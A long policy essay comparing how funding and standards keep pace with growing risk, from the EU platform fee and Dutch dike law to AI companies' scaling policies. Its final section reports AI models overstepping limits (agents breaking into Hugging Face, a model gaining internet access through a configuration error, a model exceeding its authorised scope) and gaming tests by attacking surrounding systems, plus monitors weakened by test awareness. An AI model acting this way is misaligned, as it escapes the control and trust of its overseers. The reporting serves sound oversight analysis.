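As in the earlier inspectorate example, budget growth of 3% a year makes little difference. The levy does far better, but after the crash the inspectorate is too weak from year six through year nine. Its capacity might recover more slowly than the table shows, because experienced inspectors who lose their jobs may not come back.

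Saving some of the earlier income would prevent this. Up to year five, the levy brings in 538 units more than the load requires. The shortfall from year six to year nine totals about 225 units, so an inspectorate that had saved 42% of its surplus could have kept its margin at 1 throughout. It would have to defend those savings, though, because by year five it would have nearly 80% more income than it needed, and the companies would probably ask for a lower rate, as the American banks did.

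The levy also works here only because revenue grows faster than the load. If revenue grew by 10% a year instead of 30%, the margin would fall below 1 after about two years. A cheap or free product can add a lot of danger and almost no revenue, so there is no general reason to expect revenue and load to rise together.

### The EU's fee for online platforms

The European Union avoids that problem by basing its fees on the cost of supervision. Under the Digital Services Act, a law on online content, the European Commission supervises the largest online platforms and search engines. Each year it estimates the next year's cost and divides it among the companies, mainly by their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income.

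According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the companies paid €54.8 million in 2025 for its work in 2026, all of them on time. The Commission had forecast costs of €58.2 million for 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired new staff later than planned. The extra money therefore did not add capacity right away. The Commission will take the unspent €15.7 million into account when estimating costs for 2027, so the surplus will reduce what the companies pay later instead of building a reserve.

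The companies have fought the fee in court since it began. According to the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the Commission relied on estimates from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to count users in 2023. In September 2025, the court annulled the 2023 fee decisions for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a press release on the judgments, explains that because the method of counting users was an essential part of the fee, the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, not in decisions addressed to single companies. A delegated act is a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block.

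The court did not question the duty to pay. It kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final, to give the Commission time to correct the method. Both cases were under appeal in March 2026, and by then there were eleven cases about the fee. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that the newer ones also challenge how the Commission calculates profits across a whole corporate group. The Commission has kept receiving the money so far, but the legal work takes staff time. A legislature could avoid part of this dispute by writing the formula into the law itself.

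Limiting the fee based on net income is a more serious flaw when the danger is growing. Meta and TikTok complained that the limit exempted loss-making rivals with many users and left profitable companies to pay more, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. They had an obvious interest in this argument, but they were right that a platform's losses don't make it easier to supervise.

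The fee also depends on a small number of payers. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to owe €11 million for 2024, nearly a fifth of that year's total. The Commission has not extended the model to its other large technology law, the Digital Markets Act, and had no plans to do so, according to PYMNTS's *European Commission Has No Plans for Digital Markets Act Supervisory Fee*.

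### Charging AI developers

Several people have proposed similar charges for AI. Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop (2023), writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, followed the FDA's example in suggesting mandatory fees for developers of the most powerful models. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of the revenue companies earn when people use their models. He intended it mainly to help displaced workers, but a small part of such a tax could pay for oversight. A 0.1% levy on an industry with annual revenue of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year, ten times what the American testing centre receives.

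The choice of what to charge for would matter more than the rate:

- A share of profits would exempt developers that spend more than they earn, which several leading ones have done for years.
- A share of revenue would reach those companies, but not a developer that gives a dangerous model away.
- A charge on the computing power used in training would cover free models too, but it would miss a cheaper training method that made a small model dangerous.
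- An hourly charge for testing would follow the work most closely. But where testing is voluntary, as in Britain, it would give companies a reason to refuse, and even where it is compulsory they would have a reason to resist longer tests.

The Commission's method of estimating next year's work and dividing the cost seems the best starting point. Each payer's share could depend on revenue or computing power without making the total depend on either.

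The strongest argument against any of these charges is that the testers would come to depend on the companies they test. More than 4,000 banks pay for deposit insurance, so the FDIC can upset one of them without much risk to its income. A levy on frontier AI might have fewer than ten significant payers, and one of them could threaten to move abroad or delay the fee in court. The FDA's experience suggests some protections. Developers should owe the same amount whatever the tests find, and they should have no say in which tests the money pays for. Fees should also cover work after a model's release, when new dangers may appear.

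Even so, annual appropriation is better if legislators take the danger seriously and the industry is unusually powerful. A parliament that wants independent testers can pay for them from taxes, so that they don't depend on the companies for money. A levy is mainly useful where the budget would otherwise stay flat while the load grows, and it can supplement an appropriation instead of replacing one. But if legislators cut the appropriation by the amount the levy raises, the testers gain no money and have new payers to please. The law on FDA fees guards against this by requiring a minimum of ordinary public spending on drug review.

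A crash in the AI industry would be especially hard on oversight because testers would have more work and less money. If investors lost confidence and the industry's revenue halved, people could still use every model they had already downloaded, and struggling companies might cut their own safety staff. A reserve would help, as would a standing right to borrow from the treasury. Prepaid fees probably wouldn't, since AI developers might have no spare cash in a crash.

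The legal trigger in deposit insurance would be worth copying even without a levy. A law could require a testing body to publish, each year, the number of expert hours it would take to test new models properly and the number it can supply. If it could not supply enough, the body would have to present a plan to close the gap by a fixed date. The hours required would be much harder to establish than the sum of insured deposits. Developers would benefit from a low estimate and testers from a high one, so somebody else would have to check it.

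## How can a standard be written so that it tightens in time?

A legal trigger works only as well as the standard behind it, and a fixed standard becomes looser in effect as the load grows. After the North Sea flood of 1953 killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands, a government committee proposed that the dikes of central Holland should withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. That figure stayed in use for decades while many more people and businesses settled behind the dikes, so the same chance of a flood put far more lives and property at risk.

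Rewriting the standard every few years gives the people who would pay for it repeated chances to argue for a weaker rule or a later date. American law, for example, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air-quality limits every five years. In 2011, President Obama told the agency to withdraw its draft of a stricter limit on ground-level ozone, a component of smog. The limit didn't tighten until 2015.

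Lawmakers can avoid some of these arguments by deciding in advance how a requirement will change. Dutch flood law does this most fully.

### A Dutch standard stated as risk

More than half of the Netherlands could flood from its major waters, and about a quarter lies below sea level, according to the Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's letter to parliament, *Hoogwaterbeschermingsprogramma* (2026). Since 2017, the legal goal has been that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike should face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood.

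Engineers turn this into a maximum yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of dike:

maximum chance of flooding = (1/100,000) ÷ (share of people still there × share of those who die)

Suppose half the residents of a district could leave before the water arrived, and 2% of those who stayed would die. A flood would kill 1% of the residents, so the dike would be allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 years on average. If 90% could leave, the same formula would allow one failure in 200 years. The government sets a stricter limit where a flood could kill many people at once, ruin a large part of the economy or disable vital infrastructure. It also accounted for the growth in population and wealth it expected by 2050, so the limits shouldn't become outdated as quickly as the old ones did.

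The law therefore doesn't need to be amended as the sea rises. When a higher sea pushes the chance of flooding above the legal limit, the dike's manager has to strengthen it. The original New Orleans project came with no such duty.

Because dikes take years to strengthen, each stretch also has a warning value, usually about three times as strict as the limit. If the limit is 1 in 3,000, the warning value might be 1 in 10,000. Once the chance of flooding exceeds the warning value, the manager must report it to the minister and can start planning while the dike still meets its limit.

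Every twelve years, the managers must assess all their dikes against the limits, and the government must evaluate the limits themselves. That is frequent enough for a sea that rises by a few centimetres between assessments.

### What the first assessment found

The managers finished the first assessment in 2022. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) reports that about 2,000 kilometres of flood defences needed work by 2050, up from the 2014 estimate of about 1,500. The government had set aside €12.6 billion for this work and now expected it to cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion.

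Progress since then has been slow. The Delta Programme (2024), the national plan for flood protection and fresh water, put coverage of the basic protection level at 80% in 2020 and projected only 82% by 2029. In January 2026, the minister told parliament that 230 kilometres of dike had reached the standard after about ten years of joint work by the state and the regional water authorities. Costs were rising faster than inflation, and the programme had missed some of its milestones.

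The minister gave the total to be strengthened as 1,400 kilometres, while the Delta Programme still gives about 2,000, possibly because the two figures count different things. With the minister's total, 1,170 kilometres remain for the 24 years to 2050, or about 49 kilometres a year, compared with 23 a year so far. With the Delta Programme's total, the pace would have to more than triple.

The government nevertheless told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that dike upgrades are generally on schedule for 2050, though progress and efficiency need attention. This is partly defensible, because the programme deals with the greatest risks first, so the remaining kilometres probably account for less than a proportional share of the risk. But the plan depends on doubling the pace of upgrades, so it is generous to call it on schedule.

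### The Commissioner and the fund

A 2012 law created two protections against neglect, the Delta Commissioner and the Delta Fund. The Commissioner, who looks after the long-term plan, sends the cabinet a proposal every year, and the cabinet must pass it to parliament with a reply. *Kabinetsreactie op Deltaprogramma 2026* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, 2025) is one such reply. The Fund reserves part of the national budget for water. The regional water authorities, which levy their own taxes, pay half the cost of the dike programme.

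Because the fund's budget extends far into the future, everyone can see a shortfall decades ahead. The Delta Programme's latest comparison puts the budget for 2015 to 2050 at about €29 billion and the cost at about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, so almost a quarter of the expected cost is unfunded. In September 2026, the Commissioner, Co Verdaas, presented a six-yearly review of the whole plan. He warned that spending on flood defences, fresh water and climate-proofing must rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, and that even this won't prevent all the damage from climate change (DutchNews, 2026).

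The Commissioner can't make parliament pay. In the same January letter, the minister left the next cabinet to decide on replacing the pumping station at IJmuiden and the sluices in the Afsluitdijk, a 32-kilometre dam. IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns* puts the cost of the pumping station alone at €1.4 billion to €2.3 billion. Still, it is much better for an institution to publish its own shortfall 24 years before the deadline than to discover it after a flood.

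### When a risk standard loosens

The first evaluation of the Dutch limits also shows that a standard based on risk can loosen as well as tighten. The minister announced plans to relax the limits for eleven stretches of dike and to tighten none. On the Wadden island of Terschelling, one limit would go from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100. On neighbouring Schiermonnikoog, most of the planned dike upgrade would no longer be necessary.

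The main reason was better evidence. Engineers had underestimated how many islanders could reach safety, and new flood simulations showed fewer deaths in some areas. The basic protection of 1 in 100,000 stays the same. The Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat argues that needlessly strong dikes in one place would use up money urgently needed elsewhere. That argument is reasonable when the fund is short.

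But the shortage is also a reason for suspicion, because a government can save money by assuming a faster evacuation. Outsiders can at least check the work here. The research institute Deltares did the technical analysis, and the ministry sent it to parliament. The regional water authorities accepted the method, though they wanted to take part earlier and worried that residents wouldn't understand it. Officials from the north asked for separate standards for the islands, and the minister refused in order to treat the whole country alike. Lobbying evidently continues in a system like this, but lobbyists have to argue about evacuation rates and death rates, which other people can test.

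### Dating decisions backwards on the Thames

London's tidal defences protect more than 1.4 million people. In 2012, the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published *Thames Estuary 2100*, a plan for keeping them adequate to the end of the century. The plan uses adaptive pathways, which it describes as a series of possible ways to manage the risk, with a framework for deciding when to switch from one to another. The agency can delay choosing between a modest upgrade and a large new barrier, but it has to know when each option would stop being available.

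The plan counts back from the date when protection would run out. The agency expects the Thames Barrier, whose gates close against storm tides, to stop giving enough protection in 2070. A replacement takes decades to plan, approve and build, so the agency must choose one by 2040. Keeping every option available until then has costs, including securing rights to the land each would need.

It has also fixed the heights to which owners must raise the river walls in each phase. If the sea rises faster than expected, only the deadlines move, according to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*. A landowner can therefore design a wall now without worrying that the required height will change halfway through. This seems a sensible way to avoid constantly rewriting the standard.

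The Environment Agency says it measures indicators such as the condition of the defences and the number of people in the estuary every five years, and updates the plan every ten. How often the barrier closes is an especially useful measurement. Brand and Haigh write in *Thames Estuary 2100* that it should close no more than 50 times a year on average, because it needs time out of service for maintenance. Rising seas mean more closures. If the walls upstream were higher, the gates could safely stay open during higher tides and would close less often.

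In its first full review, published in 2023, the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050, partly because of this measurement. The sea had risen at about the rate that the original plan expected, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). But the barrier was closing more often, which suggested that the walls would need raising sooner. If the agency had tracked only the sea level, it might not have changed the date.

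The review also found that the agency had underestimated how long things take. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes two corrections:

- It brought forward the choice of a new or upgraded barrier from 2050 to 2040, although the barrier's own date of 2070 had not changed. The time allowed between choice and operation therefore grew from 20 years to 30.
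- It increased the planning time for walls downstream of the barrier from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The walls must still be ready by 2040, so planning has to start by 2030 at the latest, even before anyone allows for construction.

Even these dates may be too late. According to Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, senior officials told the Financial Times in August 2026 that the barrier could need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Counting back 30 years puts the decision between 2020 and 2030, and part of that period has already passed. The Financial Times also reported that closures could reach 50 a year by 2035, 15 years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls (cited in Greenwich Wire, 2026). The agency has said publicly only that it is assessing the options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

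The Environment Agency already plans to stop using the barrier against smaller river floods, which would reduce closures. But that would raise the flood risk in parts of west London, so the barrier would stay within its limit partly because some residents had lost protection. The agency also says it owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, and moving a deadline would not by itself get the others raised.

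### How to set a trigger

A simple example shows how the pieces fit together. A town's flood wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen by another 40 centimetres. The sea rises by 0.8 centimetres a year, so the wall should last 50 years. Planning and building a new one takes 20 years, and the town adds a safety allowance of ten. It should start work when the rise reaches

limit − yearly rise × (lead time + allowance) = 40 − 0.8 × (20 + 10) = 16 centimetres

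At the present rate, that happens in year 20. The town finishes the new wall in year 40, ten years before it needs it.

If the sea had risen by 1.2 centimetres a year from the beginning, it would have reached 16 centimetres in year 13. The town would have started earlier without needing a better forecast, and it would have finished just as the old wall became too low. The allowance covers a sea that rises 50% faster or a project that takes ten years longer than planned, but not both.

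Delays in measurement can also use up the allowance. If the town reads its gauge every five years and the sea passes 16 centimetres just after a reading, half the allowance is gone before anyone starts work. The council might then spend the other half arguing about whether the reading was right. A trigger should therefore name the gauge, the person who reads it and the first step that person must take.

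### Adjusting the Montreal Protocol

Tightening a rule is harder among nearly 200 countries, because a treaty normally binds only those that ratify each change. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) gets around this for the chemicals it already lists. It works as follows:

1. At least every four years, expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the costs.
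2. Countries propose changes to the cuts or their dates, and the treaty's secretariat circulates the proposals at least six months before a meeting.
3. The countries try to agree by consensus. If they can't, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The decision binds every member, including any that voted against it, normally six months after the United Nations sends out the official notice.

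The protocol calls such a change an adjustment. Countries adopted one set in Vienna on 7 December 1995, and it came into force eight months later, on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Adding a new chemical takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. That amendment came into force in 2019, and the United States didn't ratify it until 2022.

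UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018. The original treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by about the end of the 1990s. In 1990, the members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. In 2007, they moved the main phase-out date in developing countries for a group of chemicals that deplete ozone less from 2040 to 2030.

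Only two of the seven meetings came after 1999. By then, the members had set phase-out dates for most of the listed chemicals, so there was less left to tighten. The 2018 adjustment mostly widened small exemptions, such as those for existing fire-fighting equipment. As with the Dutch limits, a procedure that makes a rule easy to change can also be used to loosen it.

Conditions favoured the treaty. A few large companies made most of the chemicals and were developing substitutes. Since 1991, a fund paid for by richer members has covered much of the cost of switching for poorer ones, which made stricter dates easier to accept. The adjustment procedure removed the wait for ratification, but it could not have made countries willing to agree. Countries that already distrust each other might refuse to join a treaty that lets a majority bind them.

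### The same methods under a load that doubles every six months

These systems suggest five parts for a standard that tightens in time: a target stated as risk, a scheduled review, a measurable trigger, an allowance for lead time and money reserved in advance. None of the systems has perfected all five. The Montreal Protocol, for instance, limits quantities of chemicals and depends on a vote rather than a measurable trigger like the Dutch warning value. The systems' designers also had slow dangers in mind, and some of the parts would work much less well than others if a load doubled every six months.

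The target is the part of a standard that holds up best over time, at least on paper. A risk limit of 1 in 100,000 doesn't need rewriting when the load doubles, because meeting it then takes more protection. But someone has to calculate the risk to know whether the limit is met. Dutch engineers have long records of water levels and can test how dikes fail. Nobody has comparable records for an engineered pathogen or a new AI model, so a numerical limit there could give a false impression of control.

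A twelve-year review cycle is useless here, because if the growth continued, the load would become about 17 million times as large between one review and the next. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public institutions review their AI rules every three or six months. The load would still grow by about 40% between quarterly reviews and double between half-yearly ones. The proposal also requires an examination of incidents and model updates, which is more promising because a major new model could then trigger a review at any time. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, and an agency that spent three months on each quarterly review would have no time for other work.

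A trigger for a fast-growing danger has to activate while the danger still looks small. The table below assumes a safety allowance of six months.

| Load doubles every | Trigger with a two-year lead time, as a share of the limit | Trigger with a one-year lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 84% | 90% |
| 2 years | 42% | 59% |
| 1 year | 18% | 35% |
| 6 months | 3% | 13% |
| 4 months | 0.6% | 4% |

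With a six-month doubling time and a two-year lead time, officials would have to start expensive work when the load was only 3% of what their safeguards could carry, and they would face accusations of overreacting. Even a small measurement error would matter, since mistaking a load of 6% for 3% would use up the whole safety margin.

They might also learn too late that the load had passed the trigger. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the Montreal Protocol had banned, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists around the world were monitoring the air for this family of chemicals, yet they took several years to identify the increase. A load that doubles every six months would grow about a thousandfold during a five-year delay.

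Shortening the lead time helps more than measuring slightly better. If the load doubles every six months, cutting the lead time from two years to one raises the trigger from 3% to 13%, by which point the evidence of danger should be easier to accept. An institution can do some of the slow work in advance, such as passing emergency powers, training inspectors and agreeing on test procedures. Even under the Montreal procedure, the load would grow fivefold over the six months' notice of a proposal and the eight months from adoption to force, as in 1995.

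A financial reserve can pay for the first response before a new budget is approved, but it cannot cover growing costs for long. Suppose an inspectorate's annual budget exactly covers its needs today and stays the same, while its necessary spending doubles every six months. A reserve worth ten years of that budget would last about two years. A reserve is also of little use if there are no trained people to hire.

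Flood engineers can't stop the sea from rising while they build, but a government can sometimes hold back a technology until protection catches up, by delaying a release or restricting who may use it. When the load grows this quickly, the trigger should therefore restrict the dangerous activity first and fund stronger safeguards second. The risk target would then put the burden of proof on developers, and any developer who couldn't show that the risk was below the limit would have to wait.

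A false alarm under such a rule would delay useful products, perhaps including medicines, and a developer might move to a country without the rule. A government also can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so the restriction has to come before release. AI companies' capability thresholds rely on the same principle, though the company that sets the threshold usually also decides whether its model has crossed it.

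## Have AI companies' safety commitments held as capabilities rose?

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a company has promised stronger protections. Leading AI developers have written such thresholds into voluntary policies since 2023, and these are the clearest rules in use whose demands should grow with the danger. They work roughly like this:

1. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon.
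2. Staff test new models for that ability.
3. Senior people decide which class a model belongs to. If the tests can't rule the ability out, a cautious company treats the model as if it had it.
4. The class determines which protections the company must have before it trains the model further or releases it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may not release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk of severe harm. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

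Like the Dutch warning value for dikes, an AI company's safety threshold triggers work before protection becomes inadequate. But the company also runs the tests, judges the results, pays for the protections and can rewrite the rule.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. A later version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the original promise as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

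Anthropic grouped the measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what much more capable models would need.

The promise had its first serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which included filters on users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run a copy). Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop those filters, which is plausible because its own rule barred it from launching the model without them.

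Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses in following the policy during its first year. For example, staff finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, so they may have understated the danger. Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it also narrowed the security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, which it called a minor revision.

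### The rewrite of February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the unconditional promise. It separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises three of the policy's four thresholds.

| What the AI could do | What the industry should show | What Anthropic plans to do alone |
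|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams don't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections |
| Help expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | The same for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's level 4 | Apply protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers |
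| Replace or greatly speed up the work of top research teams | The same even for state-backed users and the company's own staff | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish its findings |

RAND, an American research institute, rates the security of AI models on a five-level scale. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable state hackers, and level 5 should stop most of their top-priority operations. Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard in the first row. It says it can't guarantee the safety of AI as advanced as that in the last row, so its plan may fall short of what it believes safety requires.

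Anthropic gave three reasons for the change:

- **Unclear tests.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and more powerful models come out before such a trial ends.
- **Politics.** The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
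- **Limits on one company.** Some of the higher protections may be impossible without help. RAND describes its own level 5 as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argues that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It says it could have defined ASL-4 to make compliance easy, but preferred to admit the problem. That counts in its favour, since outsiders would have found a weakened definition harder to spot than a publicly announced retreat from a commitment.

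Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will wait until it matches them.

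Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, where the temptation to skip protections is greatest. The first may rarely apply, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. The second requires good evidence about every competitor. With four competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have it for all four only 41% of the time.

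Critics objected to the conditions. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant argues that Anthropic could have said from the start that its promise depended on other companies, and that "the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy is of course massive". The critic is right. Anthropic's reasons don't show that it kept the old promise, though they may show that the new policy is wiser.

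The timing is also awkward, because Anthropic dropped the promise before its most demanding requirements applied. On 10 February 2026, it said its latest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and was more subjective than it liked. It replaced the policy two weeks later. Anthropic says it wanted to restructure before reaching the higher levels, and the timing doesn't prove a worse motive.

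Some parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and discuss any gap between its own protections and what it advises the industry to do. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risk from other companies' AI, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Since April, the Trust has been able to ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic also keeps changing the policy. In May, it revised the threshold in the table's second row, and by 8 July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

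### OpenAI's first Critical model

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity under its framework. The framework faced its hardest test later that year, with an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, warned that the company could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September.

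According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working attacks on them, without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when someone gives it only a general goal.

In one test, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's protected area and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In another, the model combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

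The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt development at Critical, the highest level, until it had specified adequate safeguard and security standards. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in mid-August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was therefore still working out its rules for Critical when a model was about to reach it.

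The company released Astra on 3 September, with these conditions:

- It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with attempts to trick it, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- It applied stricter limits to accounts that it considered risky.
- Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions, and can stop it.
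- Only a small group of testers received the most advanced hacking abilities at first.

These conditions have a commercial drawback. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. Astra reached the highest danger level, which delayed its release by some weeks and restricted the product but did not prevent the release. The framework allows this if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. That wording gives a reviewer no number to check, unlike Dutch law, which sets a maximum chance of death that engineers can work with.

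A refusal rate of 91.5% is a large improvement, but the model still complied with about one in twelve forbidden requests in those tests. Whether that is acceptable is a judgement that depends on how many of those failures the other safeguards catch.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cheat on very hard hacking tasks by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, but Astra never did. This result is less reassuring because models can recognise tests. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI said that same month had become less informative in its newest model.

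The people who judge all this are OpenAI employees or members of a related board. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to require, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can oversee the decision. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July the company disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

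### The pauses and the shelved model

Several of the most demanding steps in 2026 followed accidents, so the thresholds weren't the only cause. In July, AI agents running a hacking test for OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's two-week pause followed the break-in, and the company held back its largest training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and Astra's possible rating. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

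On 20 September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company resumed training without internet access on 1 October but didn't announce this until 23 October, so for three weeks the public couldn't tell whether the pause was still in force.

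OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is probably better evidence of restraint, because the company had planned to release the model to the public in October. According to Reuters, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI changed its plans because of its own tests, without a break-in first. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed the model among those the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

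OpenAI also began to ask for more evidence before training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that a company should have to document its safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those nuclear operators already write. OpenAI admits that its own safety cases are not yet as rigorous, and in September it was still drafting the rules for them.

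Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. It will start the main training of its next model at least six weeks late, in January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Anthropic also did not say that its policy required the delay. A company can evidently show restraint without a binding promise, but it is then free to abandon that restraint at any time.

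These delays are easiest to judge against a company's lead. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a two-week pause of all its work uses up about 15% of the lead, and a six-week pause uses up nearly half. OpenAI says its autumn pause hurt its competitive position, but outsiders can't measure by how much. Anthropic's share price rose by 15.9% on the day of its announcement, so investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

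### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to then, over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team.

The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the pledged 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI said other groups would continue the research, which they could do without the promised computing power.

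The promise would have weakened with time even if OpenAI had kept it, because it was set at 20% of the computing power secured by mid-2023 and didn't grow as the company added more. If the company's computing power doubled every year, the promised amount would fall to 5% of the total after two years and 1.25% after four.

OpenAI also published no accounts for the pledge, so outsiders couldn't check how much computing power the team received, or whether the 20% was a yearly amount or a total for all four years. The monitoring that OpenAI added in 2026 may use a comparable share of computing power, but it covers the models the company is running now, while the pledge was for research on far more capable ones.

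### Why nearer promises held better

The promises that held mostly concerned near dangers and protections that someone had already described. For example, Anthropic applied ASL-3 when it couldn't rule out the danger, and OpenAI delayed Astra. The promises that changed or failed concerned distant levels or long periods, such as the undefined ASL-4 and the four-year computing pledge.

Companies may have kept some promises because they cost less, not because they were more detailed. Anthropic says it could apply ASL-3 at reasonable cost. If vagueness was the problem, companies should write the higher levels out in full, but if cost was the problem, a more detailed promise would fail too unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

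Rewriting a safety rule can be a reasonable correction. Anthropic wrote its first policy when AI models mostly answered questions, and a company should be able to correct rules written for such models. But Anthropic changed its basic promise, and did so on its own judgement. When the Dutch government decided to relax some dike limits, it kept the basic protection and relied on an outside institute's analysis.

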